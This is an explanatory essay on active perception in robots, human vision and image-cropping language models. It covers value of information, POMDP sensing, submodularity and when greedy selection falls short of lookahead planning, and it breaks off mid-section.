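# Active perception, attention and planning: whether systems that choose what to observe become planners

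## What it means for a perception system to choose its own inputs

Active perception is perception that controls its own inputs. A fixed camera records whatever passes in front of it, while a person looking for lost keys turns their head, lifts the newspaper and switches on a lamp. Roboticists began building machines that search this way around 1970, and the term "active perception" dates from the 1980s. The field now also covers human eye movements, neural networks that give some parts of their input more weight than others, and language models that crop images, query documents and delete old material from memory. In each case, something determines what the system will observe or retain next, and that choice is a sensing action.

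Suppose someone gives an image-reading model a photograph of a workshop, 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, and asks for the serial number on the pump. The digits are 12 pixels tall. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, explains that Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and that the software shrinks any image above a model's size limit. For recent models, it shrinks this photograph to 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, or 4,784 patches. The digits are then 8 pixels tall and may be illegible. If the model can still access the original file, it can crop a rectangle of 640 by 360 pixels and view it at full resolution, which takes 299 patches. Viewing all 36 such rectangles in the photograph would take 10,764 patches. If the model can't process that many, it has to choose which rectangle to view using only the shrunken version.

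In real documents, the relevant part can be an even smaller share of the page. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* includes a police form on which the model must find two vehicle licence numbers. Going by the coordinates the model returned, the first number fills about 0.03 per cent of the page.

An ordinary image classifier does not choose its inputs. It receives a picture and produces a label such as "pump", and that output doesn't affect the next input. In a system that crops, part of the output determines the next input, so mistakes carry forward. If the system crops the wrong shelf, it gets a detailed view of irrelevant objects, such as paint tins, and has less budget left. Cropping systems are also harder to test. A fixed set of photographs is enough to compare two classifiers because both receive the same pictures, but two cropping systems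 that start from the same photograph may receive different inputs from the second step on.

OpenAI suggests an intermediate design for developers who would rather not let a model run code. The model names a region, the developer's program crops it, and the model reads the crop. The model still chooses where to look, but the developer has already fixed the number of looks.

### How the idea developed

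*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) begins its history with Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey could plan how to use its cameras, range-finders and bumpers to complete a task. In a 1970 doctoral thesis, J. Martin Tenenbaum described a vision system that adjusted its camera as part of recognising what was in front of it. A year later, Barrow and Popplestone remarked that a recognition program could walk round an object or prod it, which would involve planning. They gave no method, and other researchers did not pursue the idea.

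The programme came from Ruzena Bajcsy, then at the University of Pennsylvania. *Active perception* (Bajcsy, 1988) defined the subject as the study of modelling and control strategies for perception. The models describe the sensors and the processing behind them, such as lens distortion, resolution and how one module's output affects another's. Bajcsy formulated control as a search for a sequence of steps that minimises a loss (a number measuring error or resources used) while the system seeks the most information. This formulation included planning from the start, because a search over sequences compares possible futures. But it describes the problem, and a machine may solve that problem well by methods that need less computation.

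A machine from Bajcsy's laboratory shows that a system can choose its own inputs by simple means. *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989) describes Krotkov's doctoral work on a camera that measured distance by focusing. The camera repeatedly moved its focus motor and scored the sharpness of the image by the strength of its brightness gradients, using a standard procedure called Fibonacci search to find the sharpest setting. The laws of optics then gave the distance to the object. Krotkov checked the predictions on more than 3,000 points.

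The same report separates sensing actions, which acquire data, from manipulatory actions, which change the scene. The two can overlap. In the 2016 retrospective, a robot making a Greek salad cannot find its knife, which is behind the bowl, so moving the bowl both changes the scene and acquires data.

Also in 1988, Yiannis Aloimonos and two colleagues showed mathematically that an observer benefits from controlling how it views a scene. Many vision problems, such as recovering a surface's shape from its shading, are ill-posed for a passive observer, meaning that the image does not determine a single stable answer. Aloimonos (1993) recounts in *Introduction* that several of these problems become well-posed, with linear equations, once the observer controls its own viewing geometry. The observer does not need a particular task for this to work. Fermüller and Aloimonos noted that most early studies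 used activity only in this way, to make the old reconstruction problems solvable. Aloimonos also argued that a vision system should recover only the information its tasks require, which makes purpose part of the design of vision.

By 2016 the definition of active perception had come to include purpose. Bajcsy and colleagues set five conditions for an active perceiver, which must know why it is sensing and use that to decide what to sense, and how, when and where. The "why" is the most important condition, since they concede that virtually any intelligent agent meets at least one of the five, and they exclude a fixed, prespecified control loop. But if every active perceiver has a goal by definition, the definition can't help us determine whether a system needs a goal to observe well. The broader definition, which requires only that a system control its inputs, leaves that question open. Krotkov's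 camera is an active perceiver under the broader definition but probably not under the stricter one.

### Why no system can take in everything

The human eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. Aloimonos repeats an estimate that if the whole eye had that resolution, the brain would have to weigh about 30,000 pounds. Limited computation also slowed early robots. In 1979 the Stanford Cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because after every metre it stopped for ten to fifteen minutes to process images and plan its route.

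Faster hardware has greatly relaxed these limits. OpenAI now accepts images for its gpt-6-astra model at original size up to 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or roughly 31 megapixels. The workshop photograph, at 8,160 patches, would fit at full size. Cropping for that model is partly a way to save money, because OpenAI bills by the patch. But the company still lists small text among the model's weaknesses and advises developers to enlarge it.

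Memory also limits how much a model can take in. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic counts each image patch as one visual token. The context window is all the material the model can refer to while it produces a response, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic says its flagship models can hold up to a million tokens. At 4,784 tokens an image, that is 209 images, or about seven seconds of film at 30 frames a second.

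Theory also gives reason to doubt that hardware will ever make selection unnecessary. Tsotsos proved in 1989 that a basic form of visual matching is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problem grows. He also proved that using knowledge of the task to guide processing can cut the growth in work from exponential to linear. But selection can itself be hard to compute. Ye and Tsotsos later showed that choosing the best set of robot actions for finding an object, within a fixed limit on resources, is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems. Tsotsos found in 1992 that active vision needs less computation than passive vision only under certain conditions. A system that must select will usually have to rely on an imperfect shortcut.

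### How a system learns to choose

In current systems the shortcut usually comes from training. A policy is a rule that maps the present situation to an action. For the workshop photograph, it would take the shrunken image and the question and output the coordinates of a rectangle. A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 if the final serial number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. If the only reward comes at the end, training makes the policy more likely to choose every crop in a successful attempt, including early ones that may have revealed no digits.

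*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, uses "planning" to mean any method that makes decisions by considering possible future situations before they occur. A planner needs a model of its environment, meaning some way to predict what an action would lead to, while a policy can work without one.

To crop an image, a language model makes a tool call. It writes a request, in code or a set format, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes how this works in one of Google's models. The model writes Python code that crops the image, and the software runs the code and adds the crop to the context window, where the model can inspect it before answering. Without the tool, the model gets what Doshi calls a "single, static glance" and has to guess at details it missed.

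### Choosing, goal-sensitivity and looking ahead

Engineers often divide a system into a perception component, which turns raw input into a description, and other parts that decide what to do with that description. This lets anyone worried about what the system might pursue concentrate on the parts that decide. As early as 1993, Aloimonos doubted that vision and planning could be separated so cleanly. If sensing actions are decisions, does making them well require planning toward a goal? If so, does a component built only to perceive end up containing a planner?

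The word "planner" can mean different things here. Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing*, divide a sensing system into an observer, which turns input into a belief (probabilities over the possible states of the world), and a planner, which picks where to sense next. Their example is a viewer judging the time of day in Rembrandt's *The Night Watch*. The first fixation lands on a bright patch and suggests morning. The planner then estimates how much each possible fixation would reduce the uncertainty, the eyes move to the sky, and the belief shifts to night. This planner considers possible futures in Sutton and Barto's sense, but it looks only one step ahead and does not account for what a fixation would make possible later. Yang and colleagues call such a rule greedy.

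Their classification also shows that a system can suit its task without responding to anything it sees. For example, a ship searching for a submerged submarine can follow a logarithmic spiral computed before it set out. With an open-loop strategy, the system takes one look, plans all its later looks and never revises the plan, whereas with a closed-loop strategy each observation can affect the next choice.

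A fairly exact test of goal-sensitivity is whether the choice of input changes when the downstream goal changes but the scene and the system's belief about it stay fixed. A rule that enlarges whichever region has the most fine detail fails this test, because it produces the same crop for a question about the pump and a question about the drill. The belief has to stay fixed because questions also carry information about the scene, and someone who asks about the pump has more or less told the system that there is one.

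Looking ahead helps if the photograph shows four pumps, only one of which has a serial plate, and the system is allowed two crops. A greedy selector, which maximizes its chance of reading the number on the next crop, enlarges one pump and then another, and succeeds half the time. A wide crop of all four is too coarse to read the number but shows which pump has the plate, so the second crop can read it every time. A lookahead planner finds this strategy by representing the possible second crops before it makes the first. A trained network might also start with the wide crop because attempts that began that way earned more reward. It would then have learned a multi-step policy that produces far-sighted results without comparing possible futures when it runs. Krotkov's camera did something similar with a hand-written rule, Fibonacci search, which places each measurement so that the whole series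 narrows the range as fast as possible in the worst case. Mathematicians worked out the rule in advance, and the machine only computes the next position.

| Selector | Chooses its input | Choice changes with the question | Compares later steps when it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that receives the whole photograph | no | no | no |
| Rule that enlarges the most detailed region | yes | no | no |
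| Greedy rule that enlarges the likeliest place for the answer | yes | yes | no |
| Trained network that has learned to begin with a wide crop | yes | yes | no |
| Program that searches for the shortest series of crops covering everything | yes | no | yes |
| Program that simulates pairs of crops for the question at hand | yes | yes | yes |

The covering program plans, with the objective of leaving nothing out, but it makes the same choices whatever the question is. A perception component could therefore contain a planner whose choices don't depend on the goal of the rest of the system. On the four pumps, the trained network makes the same two crops as the program that simulates pairs, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart from the crops alone. The two systems might differ on a photograph unlike anything in the network's training, where starting with a wide crop could be the wrong choice.

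## Choosing an observation as a decision problem

Decision theory provides a standard for judging sensing actions. An observation takes time or energy, so it is worth making only if the result may improve a later decision.

### The parts of the model

The model starts with a hidden state, s, which stands for facts the system can't observe directly, such as whether a valve is open. The system's belief, b, gives each possible state a probability, b(s). The system takes a sensing action, a, and receives an observation, z. The sensor's reliability enters as P(z | s, a), the probability of each observation in each state. Bayes' rule then turns the old belief into a new one:

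b′(s) = P(z | s, a) × b(s) / P(z | b, a)

The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a valve has a 10 per cent chance of being open, and a camera reads valves correctly 95 per cent of the time. The camera will report "open" with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. If it does, the probability that the valve is open is 0.095 / 0.14, or 68 per cent.

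Each sensing action a has a cost c(a). When the system stops looking, it makes a final decision d and suffers a loss L(d, s) that depends on the true state s. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a general treatment of such problems, in which the intermediate steps matter only through the final loss and the resources they use. Photographing the valve fits that description, but turning it to see whether it moves does not, because that changes the plant.

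### Two ways to score a look

One score counts how much uncertainty a look removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Expected information gain is the average drop in entropy:

IG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

Here E is an average over the observations that might come back, weighted by their probabilities.

The other score counts how much the look improves the final decision. Let R(b) be the expected loss of the best decision available under belief b, which is the minimum over d of Σ b(s) L(d, s). The value of information is then

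VOI(a) = R(b) − E[R(b′)]

The value of an observation is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the observation and do what it would have done anyway. If only one observation is possible, it is worth making when its value exceeds its cost. Control engineers extend the idea to tasks with many decisions. *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024) considers a sensor that must decide whether to send a measurement to a distant controller, and defines the measurement's value as the change it makes to the value function, which is the expected result over the rest of the task.

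### The label and the valve

A camera in a chemical plant has time for one look before a controller must record which of two products is in a drum and decide whether to treat a valve as open. The camera can check the drum's label to identify the product or check whether the valve is open, and either check gives a certain answer. The two products are equally likely, and recording the wrong one incurs a loss of 1. The valve has a 10 per cent chance of being open, and an error about it in either direction incurs a loss of 100.

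The label carries 1 bit of uncertainty and the valve 0.47, so a controller that maximises information gain would check the label. Without checking either, the controller would guess the product and be wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. It would treat the valve as closed and be wrong one time in ten, for an expected loss of 10. Checking the valve is therefore worth 20 times as much as checking the label. Tuisov uses a pair of variables with this structure to prove that maximising information gain can secure an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. That fraction shrinks towards zero as the loss from a label error does.

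An observation can be informative and still have no value for a decision. Suppose the camera reads the valve correctly only 90 per cent of the time. A report of "open" then raises the probability that the valve is open from 10 to 50 per cent, but treating it as closed is still as good as any other choice. A report of "closed" only confirms the original plan. The observation provides about 0.21 bits of information, but its value is zero because the controller has no reason to act differently after either report. In their review *Active Visual Perception*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that reducing a robot's uncertainty has practical value only if the uncertainty concerns something that can change its next decision.

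Information gain is still useful for ruling looks out. Tuisov proves that the value of a look can't exceed the largest possible loss times √(I/2), where I is the information gain in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). If the largest possible loss is 100, a look that yields 0.02 units can't be worth more than 10. This is only an upper limit, so a look with a large information gain may still have little or no value.

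The two scores coincide if the final decision is to state probabilities and the loss is −log of the probability given to the truth. In that sense an information-maximiser has the goal of reporting accurate probabilities, and it weighs each question by its uncertainty alone.

An experimenter can also use this example to measure goal-sensitivity, by holding the beliefs fixed and slowly raising the loss from a label error. The value of checking the label is half that loss, so a selector that maximises value of information will switch from the valve to the label when the loss passes 20. A selector that maximises information gain will pick the label throughout, because its choice depends on its beliefs but not on the stakes.

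An engineer can also introduce a goal by specifying what the selector should gain information about. If the selector is set to gain information only about the valve, it will check the valve. Its choices then depend on the question, but still not on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Several looks

When the system can look more than once, the worth of a look includes what it makes possible later. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the system sees only observations of the state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. If looking leaves the state unchanged and the system may stop at any time, the lowest expected total cost from belief b satisfies

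V(b) = min { R(b), minₐ [ c(a) + Σ P(z | b, a) × V(b′) ] }

where the sum runs over the possible observations z. The first term is the expected loss from deciding now. The second pays for a look, averages over its possible results and assumes the best behaviour from then on. V appears on both sides, which makes the equation recursive.

Suppose the camera in the plant can now take both looks, at a cost of 1 each. Deciding without looking has an expected cost of 10.5. Checking the valve and guessing the label costs 1.5, and checking both costs 2, so the best policy is to check the valve and stop. If each look cost 0.2, checking both would be best, and if each cost 12, checking neither would be best. If the valve might open or close between looks, the system must first adjust its belief for that possibility and then apply Bayes' rule.

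A machine can follow the best policy without solving the equation as it runs. *Cooperative Active Perception using POMDPs* (Spaan, 2008) describes two approaches. With offline methods, the value function is computed in advance, so the running system needs little computation and carries out a plan that another program made earlier. With online methods, the system is a lookahead planner that builds a tree of possible future beliefs from its current one and searches it each time it must act.

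### A controller that counts costs

Ahmad and Yu (2013), in *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a controller on this recursion and named it C-DAC, for Context-Dependent Active Controller. It minimises the expected total of three costs:

c × (time steps) + k × (switches between locations) + 1 if the final answer is wrong

They compared it with two earlier models of eye movement. Infomax, which Butko and Movellan published in 2010, chooses where to look so as to keep expected entropy low over all the remaining steps. Greedy MAP, which Najemnik and Geisler published in 2005, considers only the next step and maximises the expected probability of the most likely location. Neither model accounts for time or movement, and neither has a rule for when to stop.

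The test was a simulated visual search for a target at one of three locations. Each look at a location returned a 1 or a 0, with a 1 more likely if the target was there. The task was small enough for Ahmad and Yu to compute C-DAC's policy almost exactly, using a grid with 201 divisions along each of two axes of belief. The grid needs about 120,000 points for three locations and would need more than 10²¹ for ten, so they also developed approximations.

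When switching carried no penalty, C-DAC and Infomax behaved almost identically. Both kept looking at the most likely location until the evidence for it was strong. Greedy MAP did so badly that Ahmad and Yu left it out of the performance comparison. For many beliefs it gave several looks the same value, for instance when one location was so probable that no single look could change which was most likely.

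Ahmad and Yu then set a penalty of 0.2 for each switch and 0.1 for each time step. Infomax has no stopping rule of its own, so they gave it a stopping threshold tuned to match C-DAC's accuracy. C-DAC finished slightly sooner and switched clearly less often. Infomax's rule for where to look did not account for the switching penalty, because its objective does not include that penalty.

A second version of the task added peripheral vision by letting the simulated eye also fixate points between locations, where it got weaker evidence about two or three of them at once. Infomax now fixated only the midpoints between pairs. C-DAC did better even when switching had no cost. When each switch cost 0.005, C-DAC took a little longer and switched far less often.

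C-DAC was bound to do well on the costs it was built to minimise, so its win proves little. The simulations are more useful for showing when ignoring those costs does harm. Ignoring them made almost no difference in the simple task with free switching, but it mattered more when switching was penalised or the locations differed in the kind of evidence they gave. The simulations don't test whether people search this way, but Ahmad, Huang and Yu (2014), in *Cost-sensitive Bayesian control policy in human active sensing*, found that C-DAC matched the searches of eleven volunteers better than earlier models did.

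C-DAC also passes the test for goal-sensitivity. When Ahmad and Yu doubled the cost of time with switching free, it stopped at lower levels of confidence. Only the ratio between the costs matters, so this is equivalent to halving the cost of an error. At some beliefs, this change in stakes alone switched the decision from looking again to stopping. Infomax looks ahead by summing entropy over future steps, but it doesn't take the cost of an error into account. Ahmad and colleagues later described a one-step version of C-DAC that keeps all three costs but considers only the next look.

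### Rewarding certainty itself

Engineers often can't write down the final loss because someone else will make the final decision. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a surveillance robot that detects suspicious activity and leaves the response to its human users, who are not part of the model. Within the model, reducing uncertainty is therefore a goal in its own right.

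Spaan describes the direct way to build this in, which is to reward beliefs with low entropy and subtract a penalty for each action. But entropy is a curved function of belief, and most POMDP solvers depend on value functions made of linear pieces. Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan (2015) analysed two remedies in *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*. One approximates the curve with tangent lines. The other has the system guess the state at every step and rewards correct guesses. They proved that the two are equivalent, since each line describes the expected reward of one possible guess.

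This means that training a system to predict correctly is roughly the same as training it to be certain. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) bounded the difference in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*. With n possible answers and a reward of 1 for a correct guess, the expected reward differs from negative entropy, apart from a constant, by at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1. This bound is 0.31 for two answers. For a thousand answers it is 5.9, which is a weak guarantee because entropy itself can't exceed 6.9. They used the idea to train a pair of neural networks, one to choose sensors and the other to predict the answer from the readings, without computing a belief explicitly.

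Like entropy, a flat reward for correct guesses does not account for the stakes. In the plant, a single guess about both the drum and the valve is right 45 per cent of the time. Checking the label raises that to 90 per cent and checking the valve only to 50, so this reward favours the label even more strongly than information gain does.

A system whose only goal is to reduce uncertainty may still plan. Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan simulated a system that followed a walking person with ten cameras, using one at a time. A planner computed the policy in advance. Under the prediction reward, once the system had a good estimate of the person's position, it checked neighbouring cells where she might go next. Under a reward for keeping her in view, it kept watching the cell where she probably was, and took longer to find her after she moved. In a variant where only some cells mattered, the researchers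 removed the guesses about all the others. This added the user's priorities to a system that still only reduced uncertainty.

Spaan criticised work that minimises uncertainty for its own sake, since some of what a robot could learn is irrelevant to its job. In Spaan's simulation, four cameras and a robot watched for people and fires. A person was 20 times as likely as a fire to appear, but correctly reporting a fire earned a reward of 100, compared with 10 for a person. The resulting policies reported people until a fire appeared, then sent the robot to the fire.

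Another design combines a goal-directed planner with a sensor selector that only reduces uncertainty. In *Perception-Aware Point-Based Value Iteration for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019) let a planner choose a robot's movements while a simple rule picked the cameras that would leave the least entropy about the robot's position. In simulation, the robot earned more reward than with randomly chosen cameras. They also proved a limit on the expected loss in value, but the limit is relative to the set of cameras that minimises entropy (the equivalent of the label in the plant example), not the set that best serves the task.

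### When the description is informative

Almost any behaviour fits this model if an analyst may choose the losses after seeing the behaviour. For example, a camera that always checks the label first is optimal under a loss that penalises checking anything else first. Tuisov accepts that the framework can represent any finite procedure whose steps matter only for their effect on the final output and the resources used, and does not count this as a result.

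The same freedom appears in studies of people. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (2024) assumes that people hunting for treasure maximise a weighted sum of information gained, distance travelled and money spent, with weights that differ from person to person. If an analyst can fit the weights to each path afterwards, many paths will look optimal. The study also cites a finding that people rely more on a single good cue when information costs money. This finding is more informative because it describes how behaviour changes with price, and the data could have contradicted it.

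We can infer a system's priorities from what it gives up to make an observation. If observations were unlimited and required no sacrifice, the system could make them all, since more information never makes the best decision worse, and we could not infer its priorities from what it observed. The system must also have been able to make the observations it rejected. Li and colleagues exclude a robot that follows a fixed route, however many new images it collects, because the expected evidence played no part in choosing the route.

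The plant shows how two changes can separate three selectors:

| Selector | Original case | Label error costs 30 | Label already 95% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, label first | label | label | label |
| Highest information gain | label | label | valve |
| Highest value of information | valve | label | valve |

Each row is a prediction made in advance. An analyst could still explain a surprising choice afterwards by inventing a new loss, but a description that needs a new loss for every new case can't be used to predict choices.

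Success at the task is weaker evidence than such a shift. Li and colleagues warn that a trained robot may succeed more often because it has learned good movements, not because it gathers better evidence, and they recommend comparing it with the same robot using a fixed camera. Even a clear shift shows only that the stakes affect the choice. A short list of stored thresholds, such as "check the label if an error there costs more than 20", would produce the bottom row of the table without calculating an expected loss.

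## When one look at a time is enough and when looking ahead pays

Searching through sequences of looks soon takes too much computation. With n possible looks and m possible results for each, a search k looks deep has about (n × m)ᵏ branches. Ten cameras with two readings each give 20 branches for one look and 3.2 million for five. A greedy selector avoids this search by scoring each look as if it were the last. Its results are provably close to those of the full search on some problems, but it can lose almost all of the achievable value on others.

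### Diminishing returns

Let F(S) be the value of a set of observations S, such as the floor area that a set of cameras covers. F is submodular if, whenever a larger set T contains S and x is an observation outside T,

F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {x}) − F(T)

In words, x adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. Floor coverage has this property because a new camera may see floor that existing cameras already cover, and adding more cameras never reduces that overlap.

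In 1978 Nemhauser and colleagues proved that choosing k observations greedily achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the value of the best possible set of k. This bound is 75 per cent for two observations and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as k grows. Besides submodularity, the theorem requires that F is zero when there are no observations, that an extra observation never lowers F, and that all observations use the same amount of resources.

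To prove this, suppose the best set of k observations is worth 100 and the greedy set is worth G so far. Adding every member of the best set to the greedy set would raise its value by at least 100 − G. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those members would add at least 1/k of that amount by itself, and the greedy selector picks something at least as good. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction of the best value for all such problems unless P = NP.

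The theorem is useful for sensing because information gain often meets its conditions. Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that information gain about a hidden state is submodular if the observations are independent once that state is known. Readings from two thermometers with independent random errors meet this requirement, but images from two cameras behind the same dirty window may not, because an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

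In practice greedy selection can achieve much more than 63 per cent of the best possible result. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, found efficient exact methods for chains of variables, such as one sensor's hourly temperatures, where each value depends directly only on its neighbours. They used data from a building to choose which of 24 hourly readings to take. When they could take fewer than about half of the readings, the exact methods reduced expected uncertainty by several per cent more than greedy selection. When they could take many readings, the greedy set was almost identical to the optimal one.

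### When each result can change the next choice

Nemhauser's theorem covers a selector that commits to its whole set in advance. A system that looks, reads the result and then chooses again needs a stronger condition, which Golovin and Krause (2010) set out in *Adaptive Submodularity*. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a look, given everything observed so far, never rises as more observations come in, whatever they turn out to be. If the expected gain is also never negative, a greedy selector achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best adaptive policy with the same number of looks.

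One example is installing sensors that may fail. The engineer sees whether each sensor works before picking the next site. Another example is diagnosis by elimination, where the value of a test is the total probability of the hypotheses it rules out.

The condition is demanding because it must hold "whatever those observations turn out to be". In the earlier example, the valve has a 10 per cent chance of being open and the camera reads it correctly 95 per cent of the time. One look yields 0.30 bits on average. If the camera reports "open", the probability rises to 68 per cent, so the controller is less certain than before, and a second camera with independent errors would then yield 0.64 bits. Information gain here has diminishing returns on average but not after every result, so Golovin and Krause's theorem doesn't guarantee that a greedy selector will do well, though it still may.

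The condition also depends on the prior probabilities, so the same sensors can satisfy it under some priors but not others. Errors in the scores weaken the guarantee but need not remove it. A selector that always picks a look with at least half the best available gain still achieves at least 39 per cent of the optimum.

Golovin and Krause say their theory does not directly address problems in which observations are worth more together than separately, or problems in which observing something changes it.

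### When looks are worth more together

In a naive Bayes model, cues are independent once the hidden class is known, so information gain about the class is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin proved that value of information, which counts only improvements in the final decision, need not be submodular even in this simple model. This is because the system may have to make several observations before its best action changes.

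Their proof uses two equally likely classes and two cues, each of which indicates the right class 75 per cent of the time. The system can name a class, which scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, or abstain and score 0. After one cue, naming a class has an expected score of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, which is no better than abstaining. The two cues agree 10 times in 16, and when they agree they are right 9 times in 10. Naming the class then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so using both cues has an expected score of 0.375 overall. If each look subtracts even a little from the score, a greedy selector that stops when no single look would raise the expected score never takes the first one.

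A greedy selector that maximises information gain would do well on this problem, because each cue alone provides 0.19 bits. Information gain includes shifts in belief that have not yet changed the decision. So a score that ignores the stakes sometimes beats one that includes them, if both are calculated only for the next look.

Information gain can also miss useful observations. A system might have to tell whether two fair coins, A and B, landed differently. Logicians call this function A XOR B, for "exclusive or", and Krause and Guestrin used it to show that information gain is not submodular in general. Suppose the system can also look at a third cue, C, which gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and that it has two looks in total.

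| Looks made | Information about the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% |
| A alone, or B alone | 0 bits | 50% |
| C alone | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| C with either A or B | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| A and B | 1 bit | 100% |

Seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two differ. The greedy selector therefore picks C first, and whatever it looks at next adds nothing, so its accuracy stays at 60 per cent. A selector that considers pairs picks A and B and is always right. Scoring each observation by its decision value doesn't help the greedy selector, because seeing A alone leaves accuracy at 50 per cent.

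The greedy selector obtains 3 per cent of the available information here, and that share shrinks towards zero as C gets closer to a coin toss, so no fixed minimum percentage can be guaranteed for problems like this. The failure also depends on how many looks the system gets. C is the right choice if it gets only one, and the order doesn't matter if it gets three with no penalty for using them, because it can then inspect everything.

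A search must look further ahead when the answer depends on a longer combination of observations. If the answer depends on whether the number of heads among three coins is odd, looking at only two coins reveals nothing about it. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, proved more generally that if every set of fewer than k observations leaves the belief about the answer unchanged, a search that looks fewer than k observations ahead finds no observation worth making.

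### How often real problems have this structure

Many practical questions involve a cue whose only use is to show where to look next, such as the wide crop of the four pumps. In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a synthetic test, CUBE-NM, around such a cue. Each case belongs to one of eight classes, and the measurements come in blocks of ten. A context feature indicates which block is informative but gives no information about the class.

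Without noise, a system that reads the context first needs 3.25 looks on average to identify the class. A selector that maximises immediate information gain about the class averages 5.69 looks with three blocks and 8.94 with five. With one block there is no context to discover, and the two systems average 2.25 and 2.44 looks respectively.

Schütz and colleagues then compared methods on real data, including medical records and images. Methods that looked ahead did clearly better on several datasets, including a clinical trial and a set of clothing pictures. But one-step methods were often among the best, and there was little need to look ahead on many of the datasets.

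Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, found a similar pattern with a network trained to look ahead. They scored methods by predictive performance over a range of acquisition costs. When the system could decide when to stop, their network scored 0.89 on four synthetic datasets built to reward looking ahead, against 0.66 for the best one-step method. On eight real datasets, the scores were 0.71 and 0.68. With a fixed budget for each case, the scores on real data were nearly equal, at 0.689 and 0.686.

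*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) found much the same result when a system questioned people about their preferences. The system could ask about five of 15 preferences, and five ways of choosing the questions scored within 0.04 of one another. The paper attributes this to a belief model that already captured how preferences go together, so that one answer updated the model's estimates of many other preferences. It predicts a larger gap between the methods when the system can ask fewer questions or has a weaker model.

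These results suggest that greedy selection is a sensible default for tables of measurements, but they may understate the need for lookahead elsewhere. People usually record a variable because it predicts something by itself, so such tables may contain few cues whose only use is to show where to look next. Camera images and document indexes contain many such cues.

### Changing the score instead of searching

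A designer can sometimes avoid the XOR failure without search by having the greedy selector score looks on their information about the pair of coins, which together determine the answer, rather than about the answer itself. A and B then provide 1 bit each and C only 0.03, so the selector takes A and B.

Sengupta analysed this method for any hidden cause that determines the answer. If the observations are independent once the cause is known, and some sequence of looks is worth making, at least one look on its own provides information about the cause. On a noiseless version of CUBE-NM with seven looks allowed, a greedy selector using this method observed the context first in every trial. It reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.5 per cent for a three-step search, and used about 1/6,600 of the computation.

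The method depends on how well the designer describes the cause. If the description also includes a four-sided die unrelated to the coins, looking at the die provides 2 bits, so the greedy selector looks at the die, then at one coin, and ends at 50 per cent. Sengupta proved that such a change does not affect a two-step search scored on the actual decision. A score on the cause also doesn't depend on the goal unless someone rewrites the description for each question. If the question were only about coin A, the selector would still rate both coins equally.

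Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, designed a greedy score that takes account of the question. They list every pair of hypotheses that would lead to different answers and weight each pair by the product of the two probabilities. They then pick the test expected to eliminate the most weight, where a pair is eliminated once at least one of its hypotheses is ruled out. This score is adaptive submodular even on problems like XOR. They also showed that greedily maximizing information gain about the answer can take about n/log n times as many tests as the best policy, where n is the number of hypotheses.

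Their guarantee bounds the number of looks needed to reach certainty at 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. It implies little about results when the number of looks is fixed. On the XOR problem, looking at C breaks up 76 per cent of the weight and looking at A breaks up 75 per cent, so the selector looks at C, then A, then B. It reaches certainty after three looks, well within the guarantee, but with only two looks it would still end at 60 per cent.

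### Looking for the desk before the keys

In *A non-myopic approach to visual search*, Vogel and Murphy tested whether indirect search would emerge from lookahead without a programmer specifying it. In their example, a robot looking for keys in an office may find them faster by finding the desk first, because keys are hard to see from a distance. They simulated this search in two ways, and in both they varied how many steps ahead the controller searched.

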